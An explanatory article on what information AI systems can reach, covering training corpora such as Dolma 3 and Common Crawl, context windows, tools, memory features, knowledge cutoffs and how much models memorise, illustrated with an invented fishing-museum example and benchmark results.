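# What information an AI system can access, and how that access bears on its knowledge and its risks

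## How information reaches an AI system

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it, one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini combine a model of this kind with other software, such as a search engine or a store of notes about the user. "AI system" here means the whole combination. The model gets some of its information before release, from the text its developer trains it on. The other software gives it the rest as text while the system is running.

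Whether a system has access to a piece of information therefore depends on how that information would reach it. Access can also differ between two copies of the same model if only one operator has connected a search engine.

### Tokens, training and parameters

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. In English, a token averages about three quarters of a word. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, a guide for researchers, puts the typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Each token has a number, and the model computes with these numbers rather than letters. Until recently, models miscounted the r's in "strawberry" because the word reached them as one or a few numbers, without its spelling.

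The training corpus is the collection of text and other data from which a model learns before its release. During training, software hides what comes next in a passage, and the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of being the next one. After the words "The study found that", in Barolo's illustration, "participants" might get 8% and "women" 6%, with thousands of other tokens sharing the remainder. The software then compares this forecast with the token that really came next and computes a penalty, the cross-entropy loss:

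loss = −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token.

If the correct next word was "participants" and the model gave it a probability of 8%, the penalty is about 2.5. At 50%, it would have been about 0.7. The software then adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the penalty slightly. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Further training on example conversations and people's rankings of answers turns the text-predictor into an assistant that follows instructions.

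No one enters facts into the model one by one at any stage. A sentence that gives a museum's founding year affects the parameters only as one more prediction to improve among trillions. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its parameters alone, without looking anything up.

### Context, tools and agents

The context is the text a model processes while answering: the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, and any files or search results. Its maximum size is called the context window. For each token, the model computes how much weight to give each earlier token, so doubling the text roughly quadruples that computation. Barolo gives the limit for GPT-5, a 2025 model, as 400,000 tokens, of which 272,000 can be input. The input limit is about 200,000 English words, which is large for one conversation but tiny compared with a training corpus.

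A model without tools cannot look anything up. If asked for today's weather in Vienna, it can either guess or report that it has no current data. A tool is a function that the model can call while running, such as a web search, a page fetch or a database query. To answer the weather question with a tool, the model writes a short structured request containing the name of a weather function and the word "Vienna". The surrounding software runs the request and adds the result to the context, and the model uses that result to write its answer. Retrieval is the general term for selecting passages from an outside collection and placing them in the context.

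An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps and chooses its own tool calls. It might search a database, then search again with better terms because the first results were inadequate. Its tools depend on the installation. Barolo describes the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic introduced in November 2024 that gives a model a catalogue of the available functions and data sources.

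### Four questions about access

"Does it have access to this?" runs together four questions:

- Was the information in the training corpus?
- Did the model retain it?
- Can the system find it while running?
- May the system open the source?

In an invented example, a small fishing museum opened in 1931, and only two web pages give the year, the museum's history page and an article in a regional newspaper. A developer's web crawler copied both pages some years ago, when the newspaper was still free to read, and both went into the training corpus.

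A user now asks the model, with its tools switched off, when the museum opened, and it answers 1948. The opening year appeared twice in the corpus, but the model did not retain it (a later section covers how much text parameters can hold). The answer is therefore a guess, though its wording doesn't indicate that.

The user switches on web search. The museum has since redesigned its site and dropped the history page, but the search returns the newspaper article, with a headline about the museum's anniversary and a summary that omits the year. The system has found a source that contains the answer, yet when it tries to fetch the article, it receives a subscription notice because the newspaper has put its archive behind a paywall.

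So the corpus can contain a fact that the model fails to retain, and a search can find a page that the system is not allowed to open. A model can also retain a fact that a search can't find. If the museum had been famous, hundreds of pages would have repeated the year, and the model would probably have retained it. The model could then still state 1931 after all those pages had disappeared from the web and a search returned nothing. Information missing from the corpus may also be available through search. An article from last week is in no released model's corpus, but a search may find it in a second.

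A model can retain a fact yet fail to recall it when asked directly. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, without tools, on 2,150 facts drawn from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original text up to the point where the answer appears. They counted it as known only if the model also answered four questions about it, in different wordings and in both directions, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Passing meant getting more than half of the gradable responses right. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, yet they could not recall 25–33% of them when answering directly. When models wrote out intermediate reasoning before answering, they recalled 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not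 recall directly.

Some of the gap is by design, because "encoded" requires only one success and "known" requires four. Wikipedia is also a favourable source, because developers tend to prioritise it, so the figure of 95–98% is weak evidence about a museum with two web pages. But the finding suggests that a model that answers 1948 may still have 1931 in its parameters and be able to retrieve it only when the question resembles the original article.

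The same model also gets different scores for memory, search and reading. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) used separate tests for answering factual questions from memory, answering questions with a search tool, and writing long answers that stayed within a supplied document. They confirmed that Wikipedia contained the answer to every memory question, so the information was very probably in each model's training corpus. These are some of their results, as percentages of accurate responses.

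| Model | From memory | With a search tool | From a supplied document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 83.8 | 69.0 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 69.6 |
| o3 | 57.1 | 74.8 | 36.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6 | 73.2 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 67.9 | 58.3 |

The three tests use different questions, and the team picked memory questions that a set of open models had found hard, so the difference between two columns doesn't measure the benefit of search. The ranking of models is more informative. OpenAI's o3 beat Claude 4.5 Opus by about 26 points from memory but trailed it by about 26 when working from a document. All of these models have newer successors.

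### Having a passage and using it

Suppose the newspaper lifts its paywall and the article enters the system's context. According to the article, the museum was founded in 1931 and moved to its present building in 1954. The system now has full access to the founding date, but it may still answer that the museum was founded in 1954.

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of failure on harder material. Experts wrote 500 contexts around knowledge that models were unlikely to have seen in training, such as the legal system of a fictional country or the manual for a new product. They also wrote 1,899 tasks that required this knowledge, and the contexts contained everything needed to solve them. Without the context, the solving rate was below 1%, which confirms that parametric knowledge was of almost no help. With it, ten leading models of the time solved 17.2% of the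 tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

In one task, the context was the documentation for a fleet of delivery drones. The user wanted an urgent delivery of hazardous goods and demanded a function for overriding the safety checks, but the documentation contained no such function. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use one. However, the alternative it wrote omitted the airspace request that the documentation requires and did not fill in the drone's number or the destination.

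Each task has a checklist averaging 16.6 items, and one missed item fails the whole task, so a 17.2% pass rate does not mean that models missed five sixths of the information in the context. At least a third of the failed answers contained format errors, which concern layout rather than knowledge. But more than half of each model's failed answers ignored something in the context, and at least 60% misapplied something in it (an answer could do both).

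*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) checked whether the benchmark's tasks and contexts supply what its checklists require. It traced 95.5% of about 17,500 required items to the task or its context. Only 0.4% were impossible to derive, and the rest were too short to judge. Twelve existing methods for helping models with such material brought limited gains over supplying the full context.

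Newer models have not closed the gap on comparable work. Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a page of benchmark results, includes a test in which models answer professional questions from supplied spreadsheets. Gemini 4 Argon has the top score, 38.3%, and GPT-6 Astra scores 22.9%. Spreadsheet work requires calculation as well as reading, so these scores reflect both abilities.

Models tend to use information less accurately as their context gets longer. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which models used the middle of a long context less accurately than its beginning or end, and in which 18 leading models performed worse well before reaching their stated limits. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), 26 models answered questions about supplied documents. When the context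 grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the median model lost 10.4 percentage points of accuracy. Most models also invented answers more often when asked about things the documents never mention. For Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, the rate rose from 42% to 54%. One model lost no accuracy, so the decline is apparently avoidable.

### Why context does not change the parameters

When a model answers a question, it runs the context through its parameters and produces tokens. This does not change the parameters, as training does when software computes a penalty and adjusts them to reduce it. Aalto University's *Limitations of Prompting*, a course page, gives the example of a model whose training data end in January 2025. It cannot reliably report the result of an election held in March 2025. Given a trustworthy report of the result, it can answer from that report, but its parameters stay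 the same. In a new conversation without the report, it again cannot reliably give the result.

Researchers are working on exceptions. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, comments on a November 2026 paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues in which a model adjusts its own parameters, or weights. The model was tested on repairing a damaged version of itself, which is some way from absorbing news through ordinary use. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* explains why companies hesitate to let released models alter themselves routinely. They would need reliable ways to protect privacy, keep out planted falsehoods, stop new learning from erasing old, and undo a bad update.

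Many chatbots appear to learn about their users through a feature that the companies call memory, which saves text. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, from August 2026, describes a list of short files, one per topic, which the user can read, edit or delete. Claude can also search a user's past chats. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that it does so by retrieval and that each search appears in the conversation as a tool call. ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of notes that the system wrote during conversations. Since April 2025, a background process has also compiled notes from past chats. According to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 account of the feature, the newest version revises the notes as time passes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore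 in July 2026".

In each case, the software adds saved text to the context of a later conversation. If the user in the museum example tells the chatbot to remember that the museum opened in 1931, the chatbot can use that note in the user's later chats. Another user asking the same model may still get 1948. Deleting the note keeps it out of future answers, but deleting the chat in which the user mentioned the year may leave the note in place. Users cannot look up and correct a fact in the model's parameters as they can a saved note.

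Saved text can still reach a model's parameters through later training. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* states that the company may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. Business and education workspaces are exempt by default. The museum's year could then enter the training data of a later model, which might or might not retain it.

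## What training corpora contain and where they stop

A model can learn the museum's founding year in training only if the corpus contains a page that gives it. For most commercial models, outsiders can't check whether it does. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research organisation, publishes the text it trains its models on and the code that prepares that text, so anyone can trace how web pages become training data and see where a page might be left out.

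Ai2's *Olmo 3* announced a family of fully open models on 20 November 2025. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe how they built the models' training corpus, Dolma 3. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presented a newer fully open family on 30 November 2026, but its largest model has only 2.7 billion parameters, compared with 32 billion for the largest Olmo 3 model. Dolma 3 is therefore a better guide to what goes into a large model.

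### Common Crawl

About three quarters of the text in Dolma 3's main training mix comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit founded in 2007 that copies web pages and gives the copies away. According to Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, its latest crawl ran from 6 to 19 November and collected 2.20 billion pages from 41.2 million hosts. A host is roughly one website, or one section of a large site with its own address. That averages about 53 pages per host, a small sample of any newspaper's archive.

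Common Crawl leaves out a lot of the public web, though Barolo likens it to an automated snapshot of everything publicly available online. Vaughan (2025), in *July 2025 Crawl and Web Graphs*, reported that the July 2025 crawl took pages from 47.6 million hosts. The accompanying map of links, compiled from three months of crawls, listed 481.6 million hosts, about ten times as many, though some of the additional hosts may be dead or empty. The crawler also skips pages whose owners have disallowed crawling (a later section covers these refusals), and it doesn't log in to sites.

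Since the crawler can't fetch every page, it needs a way to choose. Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, describes how Common Crawl ranks sites by harmonic centrality:

H(x) is the sum of 1/d(y, x) over all other sites y, where d(y, x) is the number of links on the shortest route from y to x.

A site's score rises by 1 for each site that links directly to it and by a third for each site three links away. Sites with high scores get more of their pages crawled. A national museum with thousands of incoming links scores much higher than a small fishing museum that only the local tourist office links to.

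Successive crawls also overlap. Common Crawl's home page, *Open Repository of Web Crawl Data*, advertises more than 300 billion pages in total and 3–5 billion new ones each month. The November 2026 crawl contained fewer than 3 billion pages, and only 767.9 million of its addresses, about 35%, were new to Common Crawl. The 300 billion total therefore counts many pages several times.

English accounts for somewhat over 40% of the pages in recent crawls, according to Common Crawl's statistics. Russian, German, Japanese, Chinese, Spanish and French follow with around 4–6% each, and thousands of languages have almost no pages. The page counts behind these shares depend on sites' restrictions and on limits to the crawling rate, and they don't measure popularity, according to *Common Crawl × Hugging Face Storage Buckets*, a guide to searching the archive's index.

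### From web pages to a training corpus

Ettinger and colleagues started with 104 Common Crawl archives from mid-2013 to the end of 2024. They counted only documents during cleaning, so token counts exist only for the last two stages.

| Stage of the web text | Documents left | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Text extracted from the crawls | 252.6 billion | no count |
| After rule-based and language filters | 38.7 billion | no count |
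| After removal of identical documents | 12.8 billion | no count |
| After removal of near-identical documents | 9.8 billion | no count |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion | 8.14 trillion |
| In the training mix | 3.15 billion | 4.51 trillion |

**Text extraction.** A web page is a file of layout code, scripts and menus with some text in between. The average page in the November 2026 crawl is about 190 kilobytes, while the average document in Dolma 3's cleaned web text is under 4. The choice of extraction software affects the finished model. *DataComp-LM* (2024) compared two extraction programs with the ready-made text files that Common Crawl supplies, and both programs raised a model's overall benchmark score by at least 2.5 points. The Olmo team also used one of them, Resiliparse, which ran eight times as fast as the other.

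**Rules and language.** A series of simple filters then removed about 85% of the documents. Length limits removed 40%, mostly pages that were too short or too long to be useful. Another 22% had too many symbols or too few letters, and 13% contained too much repetition. Smaller cuts removed spam and adult sites, pages consisting of phrases such as "items in cart", and pages with many suspicious sentences. If the museum's history page were just a photograph and two lines of text, it would probably have been removed at this stage.

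A language classifier removed documents in which it detected no English. These were just 2.4% of the original documents, although more than half of a typical crawl is in other languages. The classifier ran late in the sequence, so earlier filters must already have removed most of the non-English pages. If a museum described itself only in Norwegian, its own page would be excluded from this part of the corpus.

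**Duplicates.** Two thirds of the remaining documents were exact copies of others. The team then looked for near-copies, such as one press release on several sites with different headers. It broke each document into overlapping sequences of tokens and compared the resulting sets:

similarity of A and B = (sequences in both A and B) / (sequences in A or B or both).

The procedure was designed to catch pairs with a similarity of 0.8 or more, and kept the copy that the crawler fetched most recently. Finally, the team removed long passages that recurred across documents, which cut another 14% of the text but few whole documents. Developers have handled duplicates in different ways. *Dolma* (2024), the account of the first corpus in the series, describes removing pages with the same address, then identical documents, then repeated paragraphs.

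Removing duplicates from a corpus also affects what a model learns. If 1,000 sites copy one announcement of a museum's anniversary, the corpus may keep only one copy, while 20 articles about the museum by different journalists can all survive. How often a fact appears in the finished corpus therefore depends more on how many people wrote about it in their own words than on how many pages carried it.

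**Quality.** A second classifier gave each surviving document a quality score. The team had trained it to tell ordinary web text from a set of preferred examples, which included answers written for chatbots, conversations with chatbots and plain-language explanations from a Reddit forum. The score measures resemblance to those examples, so an accurate but dry list of local museums could score poorly. *Dolma* acknowledges that the widely used term "quality filter" "does not appropriately describe the outcome of filtering a dataset."

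The team sorted documents into 24 topics and, within each topic, discarded the lowest-scoring 40%. It repeated the best ones. The number of copies followed a curve:

copies(x) = 0 for x < 0.4

copies(x) = C · (x − 0.4)^p · e^(λ(x − 0.4)) for x ≥ 0.4

Here x is a document's rank within its topic, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The team chose C, p and λ for each topic so that the average number of copies gave the amount of text the mix needed, with a maximum of about seven copies for the top group. Suppose a topic has 100 billion tokens and the mix needs 60 billion. A simple cut would drop the bottom 40% and use each remaining document once. The curve instead uses the best documents several times and leaves out many of the middling ones.

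In tests with small models, the curve beat every simple cut the team tried. The improvement in predicting answers to general questions was modest, from 1.031 to 1.000 bits per byte (lower is better). Improvements in mathematics and code were larger.

To decide how much of each topic and source to include, the team trained many tiny models on different mixtures and measured how well each predicted the answers to a set of test questions. It then fitted a formula to the results and used it to pick the mixture it predicted would do best on average. For web text, this greatly increased the share of science, mathematics and software. The finished mix also draws on other collections.

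| Source | Tokens available | Tokens in the mix | Share of the mix | Latest material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% | December 2024 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% | December 2024 |
| Code from GitHub | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.9% | no date given |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.6% | September 2024 |
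| Scientific papers with their formulas in LaTeX | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.9% | April 2023 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% | March 2023 |
| Total | 9.31 trillion | 5.93 trillion | 100% | |

The code appears about three times and the mathematical pages more than four times. The separate Wikipedia collection supplies less than one token in 2,000, but web pages also contain copies of Wikipedia text, and the team used Wikipedia again in a later stage of training.

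Ai2 collected the 238 million PDFs with its own crawler, which obeyed sites' restrictions and did not bypass paywalls. The team removed documents that exposed private information, taking the type of document into account. A conference paper that gave a researcher's name and employer could stay, since researchers publish those details on purpose, but a bank statement with the same details could not. This step removed 4.9% of the PDFs that reached it, and 108 million were left after the final filters.

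About one in 80 of the original web documents contributed to the training mix. This ratio overstates the loss of information, because many of the others were copies, fragments or spam. Even so, two thirds of the cleaned and deduplicated documents were also left out. The crawler had copied both the museum's history page and the newspaper article, but either could have been among the documents left out.

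### Synthetic text

After the main stage of training, the Olmo team (Ettinger and colleagues) trained its models on another 100 billion tokens. The team labeled more than half of this text as synthetic, meaning that a model had written or rewritten it. One model turned Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions, and another wrote questions about Wikipedia passages. For mathematics, the team generated 100 similar problems from each of 7,500 existing ones, with solutions in computer code and in conversation.

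Synthetic text can expose a model to a fact more often and in more wordings, but it isn't a new source of facts about the world. When a model writes a question about a Wikipedia passage, the question contains information from the passage, plus anything the model learned in training or made up. If no source mentions a particular museum, generating more text about museums won't supply its founding year. Mathematics and code are different because software can often check whether a newly generated solution is right.

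### Corpus size and the stock of public text

Dolma 3's main mix is small by current standards. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was trained on about six times as many tokens, which comes to roughly 36 trillion. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports 20.7 trillion tokens for a more recent model, whose corpus combines Common Crawl pages up to October 2025 with code, PDFs and a large amount of synthetic text.

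In *Will We Run Out of Data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) at the research group Epoch AI estimate that about 300 trillion tokens of public human-written text are usable for training, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate excludes low-quality text and allows for using the rest more than once. A corpus of 36 trillion tokens would be 12% of the central estimate, or between 4% and 36% across the interval.

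If some of the tokens in such a corpus are synthetic, these percentages overstate how much of the public's writing it covers. The estimate also excludes private text, such as emails, company files and medical records.

Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032 if corpora kept growing at the same rate. The corpora above are well below the central estimate of the stock, but they belong to developers who publish their sizes, and the largest closed models may have been trained on considerably more.

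### How developers acquire books

Dolma 3 has no separate collection of commercially published books. Other developers have worked hard to get them, because books offer long, edited text that the open web mostly lacks. Anthropic's efforts are the best documented, because authors sued the company. According to a June 2025 ruling by the US judge William Alsup, Anthropic first downloaded more than seven million pirated copies from online libraries, then in 2024 hired a former head of partnerships at Google's book-scanning project to obtain "all the books in the world".

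Anthropic then spent many millions of dollars on printed books, many of them second-hand. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. Alsup ruled that scanning the purchased books in this way and training on books were both fair use, meaning that US copyright law allows them without the owner's permission. He ruled that keeping pirated copies as a permanent library was not fair use. Anthropic settled the claims over the pirated copies for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works.

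The ruling also shows that a developer's library is a poor guide to its training corpus. Anthropic selected only some of its books for training and kept pirated copies of others even after deciding not to train on them.

### What developers disclose

Anthropic's book collection became public through a court case. Barolo notes that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually volunteer only basic facts about their training data, such as the knowledge cutoff, the size of the corpus or its main sources.

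Even developers that release their models for download often disclose little about the text they trained them on. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) scored the documentation of 41 downloadable releases from 17 model families on 24 yes-or-no questions about data, computing power and training methods. The mean score was 8.90 and the median was 6. The 14 releases that came with training code and data, including Olmo 3, scored between 14 and 18, while none of the other 27 scored above 10.

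Corpus size is the easiest detail to find, since 37 of the 41 releases give it. Only three met the requirement for describing the mix of subjects, and only two met the one for languages. Readers can therefore often learn that a corpus has 20 trillion tokens, but not whether it includes much Norwegian or local history.

A release gets no credit for partial information, so it can score zero even if the developer has said something on the subject. GPT-5.6 made the first pass through the documents, but both researchers then checked every score.

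Disclosure is not improving. Across 24 comparisons of consecutive releases in the same family, scores fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, scored 6 in its first three entries and 3 in its latest. Meta's first Llama report listed its data sources and the share of each. Later Llama reports describe the processing in more detail but have no equivalent list.

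The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. Providers must name the main public datasets they used, describe data they licensed, collected from users or generated with other models, and list the web domains they scraped most heavily. For large companies, the list must cover the top 10% of domains by amount of content scraped. Providers of models placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

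California's AB 2013, which has applied since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets, including their sources, when the data was collected, and whether they contain copyrighted, personal or synthetic material. Under either law, a summary can be complete without mentioning any particular page. A newspaper might learn that a developer scraped its domain, but the museum's visitors still couldn't learn whether the anniversary article was in the corpus.

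### The stated knowledge cutoff

Developers usually disclose a knowledge cutoff, the date after which the corpus is said to contain nothing. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 with a cutoff of 30 September 2024, so the model was more than ten months out of date on its first day. This gap arises because developers need time to prepare the data and to train and test the model, and it grows for as long as people keep using the model.

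A single end date for a corpus also hides differences between its sources. Dolma 3's web pages run to the end of 2024, but its Wikipedia collection stops in March 2023 and its LaTeX papers in April 2023. Suppose someone corrected the museum's founding year on Wikipedia in mid-2023. The Wikipedia collection would still have the error, but the corpus might also include a web page that quotes the corrected article.

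### The effective cutoff

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the idea of an effective cutoff, the date that best matches what a model has learned from a given source. Their method needs no access to the training corpus. It takes many dated versions of the same documents, such as monthly versions of Wikipedia articles, and measures how well the model predicts each one, using the same kind of measurement as the penalty in training. If the model predicts the versions from early 2021 best, its effective cutoff for Wikipedia is early 2021, even if the developer gives a different date.

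Effective cutoffs often differed greatly from the stated ones, and they varied between sources within one model. *Dated Data* examined open corpora and traced the mismatch to two causes.

First, new crawls contain a lot of old text. A crawl's date is when the crawler fetched the pages, which may be far older. About 65% of the addresses in the November 2026 crawl had already appeared in earlier ones, and many of those pages will not have changed since. Suppose the museum appointed a new director in June 2024. A crawl that December might find the new name on three pages and the old name on 40 outdated ones. The model would then learn mostly the old name, even though the crawl was made six months after the change.

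The other cause is duplicate removal that fails to match old and new versions of the same document. An article can go through hundreds of small revisions, and copies of many of them end up on other websites. If a few differences in wording or formatting get the old copies past the filter, they can outnumber the current version.

Dolma 3's rule of keeping the most recently fetched copy should help, but only partly. The team searched for near-duplicates separately within 32 portions of the corpus, so two versions in different portions could both survive. The rule also depends on when the crawler fetched a page rather than when its text was written. If a site still hosts a 2019 copy of an article and the crawler visits it in December 2024, that copy can displace a 2023 version fetched a year earlier.

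Even a perfectly filtered corpus would be thin on recent events, because people go on writing about an event for years. Hurricane Helene struck Florida on 26 September 2024, four days before GPT-5's stated cutoff. News reports on 30 September put the death toll at more than 100. The US National Hurricane Center's report of March 2025 attributed about 250 deaths to the storm. A corpus that ended exactly at the cutoff could have included early figures for the hurricane, but none of the later investigations. The same corpus could have included nine years of articles, books and court records about an event in 2015.

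Later tests have approached the problem with questions about dated events. *LLMLagBench* (2025) looks for the date after which a model's answers get worse, then compares it with the cutoff that the developer or the model gives. xAI's Grok-4 answered consistently well about events from the start of 2021 until late 2024. On later events, its accuracy dropped and it refused to answer much more often.

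Refusals complicate such tests because a model trained to decline questions about anything after a certain date may do so even where it has some knowledge. Grok-4's refusals began at about the same date as its drop in accuracy, which suggests that its declared limit is close to its real one. The sharp drop is compatible with the results of *Dated Data*, since a model may know the main news up to late 2024 and still reproduce the 2022 version of a Wikipedia article.

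Outdated knowledge can matter in practice, though its effect is hard to isolate. Cacioli and colleagues (2025), in *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?*, wrote 363 questions from two versions of a US guideline for treating COVID-19. On questions based on the newer version, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, whose cutoffs came after it, scored above 90%. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, whose cutoffs came before it, scored 76% and 35%. But the newer models are also generally more capable, and the newer version can't explain the 41-point gap between the two older models, since neither was trained on it.

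## How much of its training text a model remembers

In the museum example, the founding year appeared twice in the training corpus, but the model still answered 1948. *MAPLE* (Joo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models fail this way on real facts. The study used OLMo 2, an earlier model family from Ai2, because anyone can search its corpus. The researchers took facts with a single correct answer from a 2022 copy of Wikipedia and kept 1,303 for which a sentence stating the fact appears word for word in the corpus. Without looking anything up, the 7-billion-parameter version answered 46.9% of the questions correctly, and the 32-billion-parameter version answered 63.2%.

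Some of the missing answers were in the parameters but hard to retrieve. When the smaller model wrote out what it could recall about the subject before answering, its score rose to 56.3%. It corrected 23% of its earlier failures but got 6% of the questions it had previously answered correctly wrong.

### Bits per parameter

The number of parameters limits how much a model can retain. Researchers measure this capacity in bits. One bit can distinguish between two equally likely options, and n bits can distinguish among 2ⁿ. If a museum is equally likely to have opened in any of 512 years, storing the correct year takes 9 bits.

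Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies, because they could calculate exactly how much information these contained. Each person had a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and working city. A program drew the first five at random, and the employer determined the working city. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 fields and 263 employers, so one person's details carry about 47 bits:

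log₂(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263) ≈ 46.6

The researchers varied the size of the models and the number of people, up to 20 million, and calculated how many bits each model must have stored to answer as accurately as it did. After enough training, models of all sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which the researchers estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined.

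That result needed favourable conditions. The models saw each fact 1,000 times, usually in varied wordings. With 100 exposures, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, models that saw the useful facts 100 times stored about a twentieth as much as they did without the junk. With 1,000 exposures, the junk reduced storage by a factor of only 1.3. Putting a label such as "wikipedia.org" in front of the useful text cut the twentyfold loss to twofold.

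Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random sequences of tokens instead. Random text has no grammar or patterns to learn, so a model can predict it better than chance only by memorising it. They calculated:

memorised bits = N · S · log₂V − (bits needed to encode the data using the trained model)

A sequence of 64 tokens drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 2,048 contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits, because each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits. If a trained model gives every correct token a probability of one half, encoding the sequence with the model takes only 64 bits, so the model has memorised the other 640.

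As the researchers added sequences, the amount the model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of each parameter raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra precision did not help the model memorise more.

These models had at most 20 million parameters, so applying the figure to a model 50,000 times larger is a big extrapolation. The figure also depends on the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter in a similar experiment with random labels. The estimates are best read as orders of magnitude.

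Even so, they allow a rough comparison between a model with a trillion parameters and a corpus of 30 trillion tokens, assuming about 4 bytes of text per token.

| Quantity | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity at 2 bits per parameter | 1 trillion × 2 ÷ 8 | 250 gigabytes |
| Capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter | 1 trillion × 3.6 ÷ 8 | 450 gigabytes |
| Raw text of the corpus | 30 trillion × 4 | 120 terabytes |

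The raw text is 270 to 480 times larger than the model's capacity. This exaggerates the shortfall, because ordinary text is highly predictable and so compresses well. If a good compressor needs one bit for each byte of text, the corpus shrinks to 15 terabytes, which is still 33 to 60 times the capacity. A model of this size therefore can't retain the wording of most of its training text.

Facts take up much less space than wording. Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate for Wikipedia and textbooks comes to less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word. At that rate, the roughly 22 trillion words in the corpus would contain about 1.9 terabytes of knowledge, roughly eight times what the model could hold at 2 bits per parameter. But the web repeats facts far more than textbooks do, so the corpus probably contains much less distinct knowledge than that. A large model may therefore have the capacity to retain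 a good share of the facts in its corpus. A bigger obstacle is that most facts appear far fewer than 1,000 times.

### How frequency affects recall

*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys how models lose the long tail, the many facts that each appear only rarely in a corpus. Every training step adjusts the same parameters. A common fact causes many adjustments in the same direction, but a rare one causes only a few, which later steps can overwrite. Models also represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so concepts overlap and interfere with one another, which affects rare ones most. Rare names pose a further difficulty because the vocabulary often splits them into many short tokens.

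In *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), Smith, Shock and colleagues looked for a formula that relates recall to model size and frequency. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from climate change to preventing school dropout in rural areas. The models produced 8,913 references. An automated service that Smith co-founded checked whether each one existed and had the right details, and it agreed with human reviewers on 94.4% of their ratings. Each reference then received a quality score from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance.

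The researchers fitted the formula to 3,661 references from 16 open models whose sizes are public:

quality = σ(a · log₁₀P + b · log₁₀S + c), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic in a large index. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The fitted values are a = 1.48, b = 0.46 and c = −5.19.

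The two slopes imply that a model ten times larger gets the same score on a topic about 1,600 times rarer. Multiplying P by 10 adds 1.48 to the sum inside the brackets, and log₁₀S must fall by 1.48 / 0.46 ≈ 3.2 to cancel that. For example, the formula gives a model with 40 billion parameters a score of 0.49 on a topic with 1.2 million works, and gives a model with 400 billion the same score on a topic with about 730. Having ten times as many works on a topic raises the score about as much as doubling the size of the model.

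The figure of 1,600 is very uncertain. Shifting each slope by one standard error in opposite directions gives a range of about 600 to about 5,500. S is also only a proxy for frequency, because the researchers couldn't count mentions in the models' training corpora. In addition, a topic with more papers gives a model more papers to choose from.

Model size alone explains 42% of the variation in scores, and adding frequency raises that to 60%. Much of the rest probably comes from differences in training, since scores for models of the same size differed by up to 0.23.

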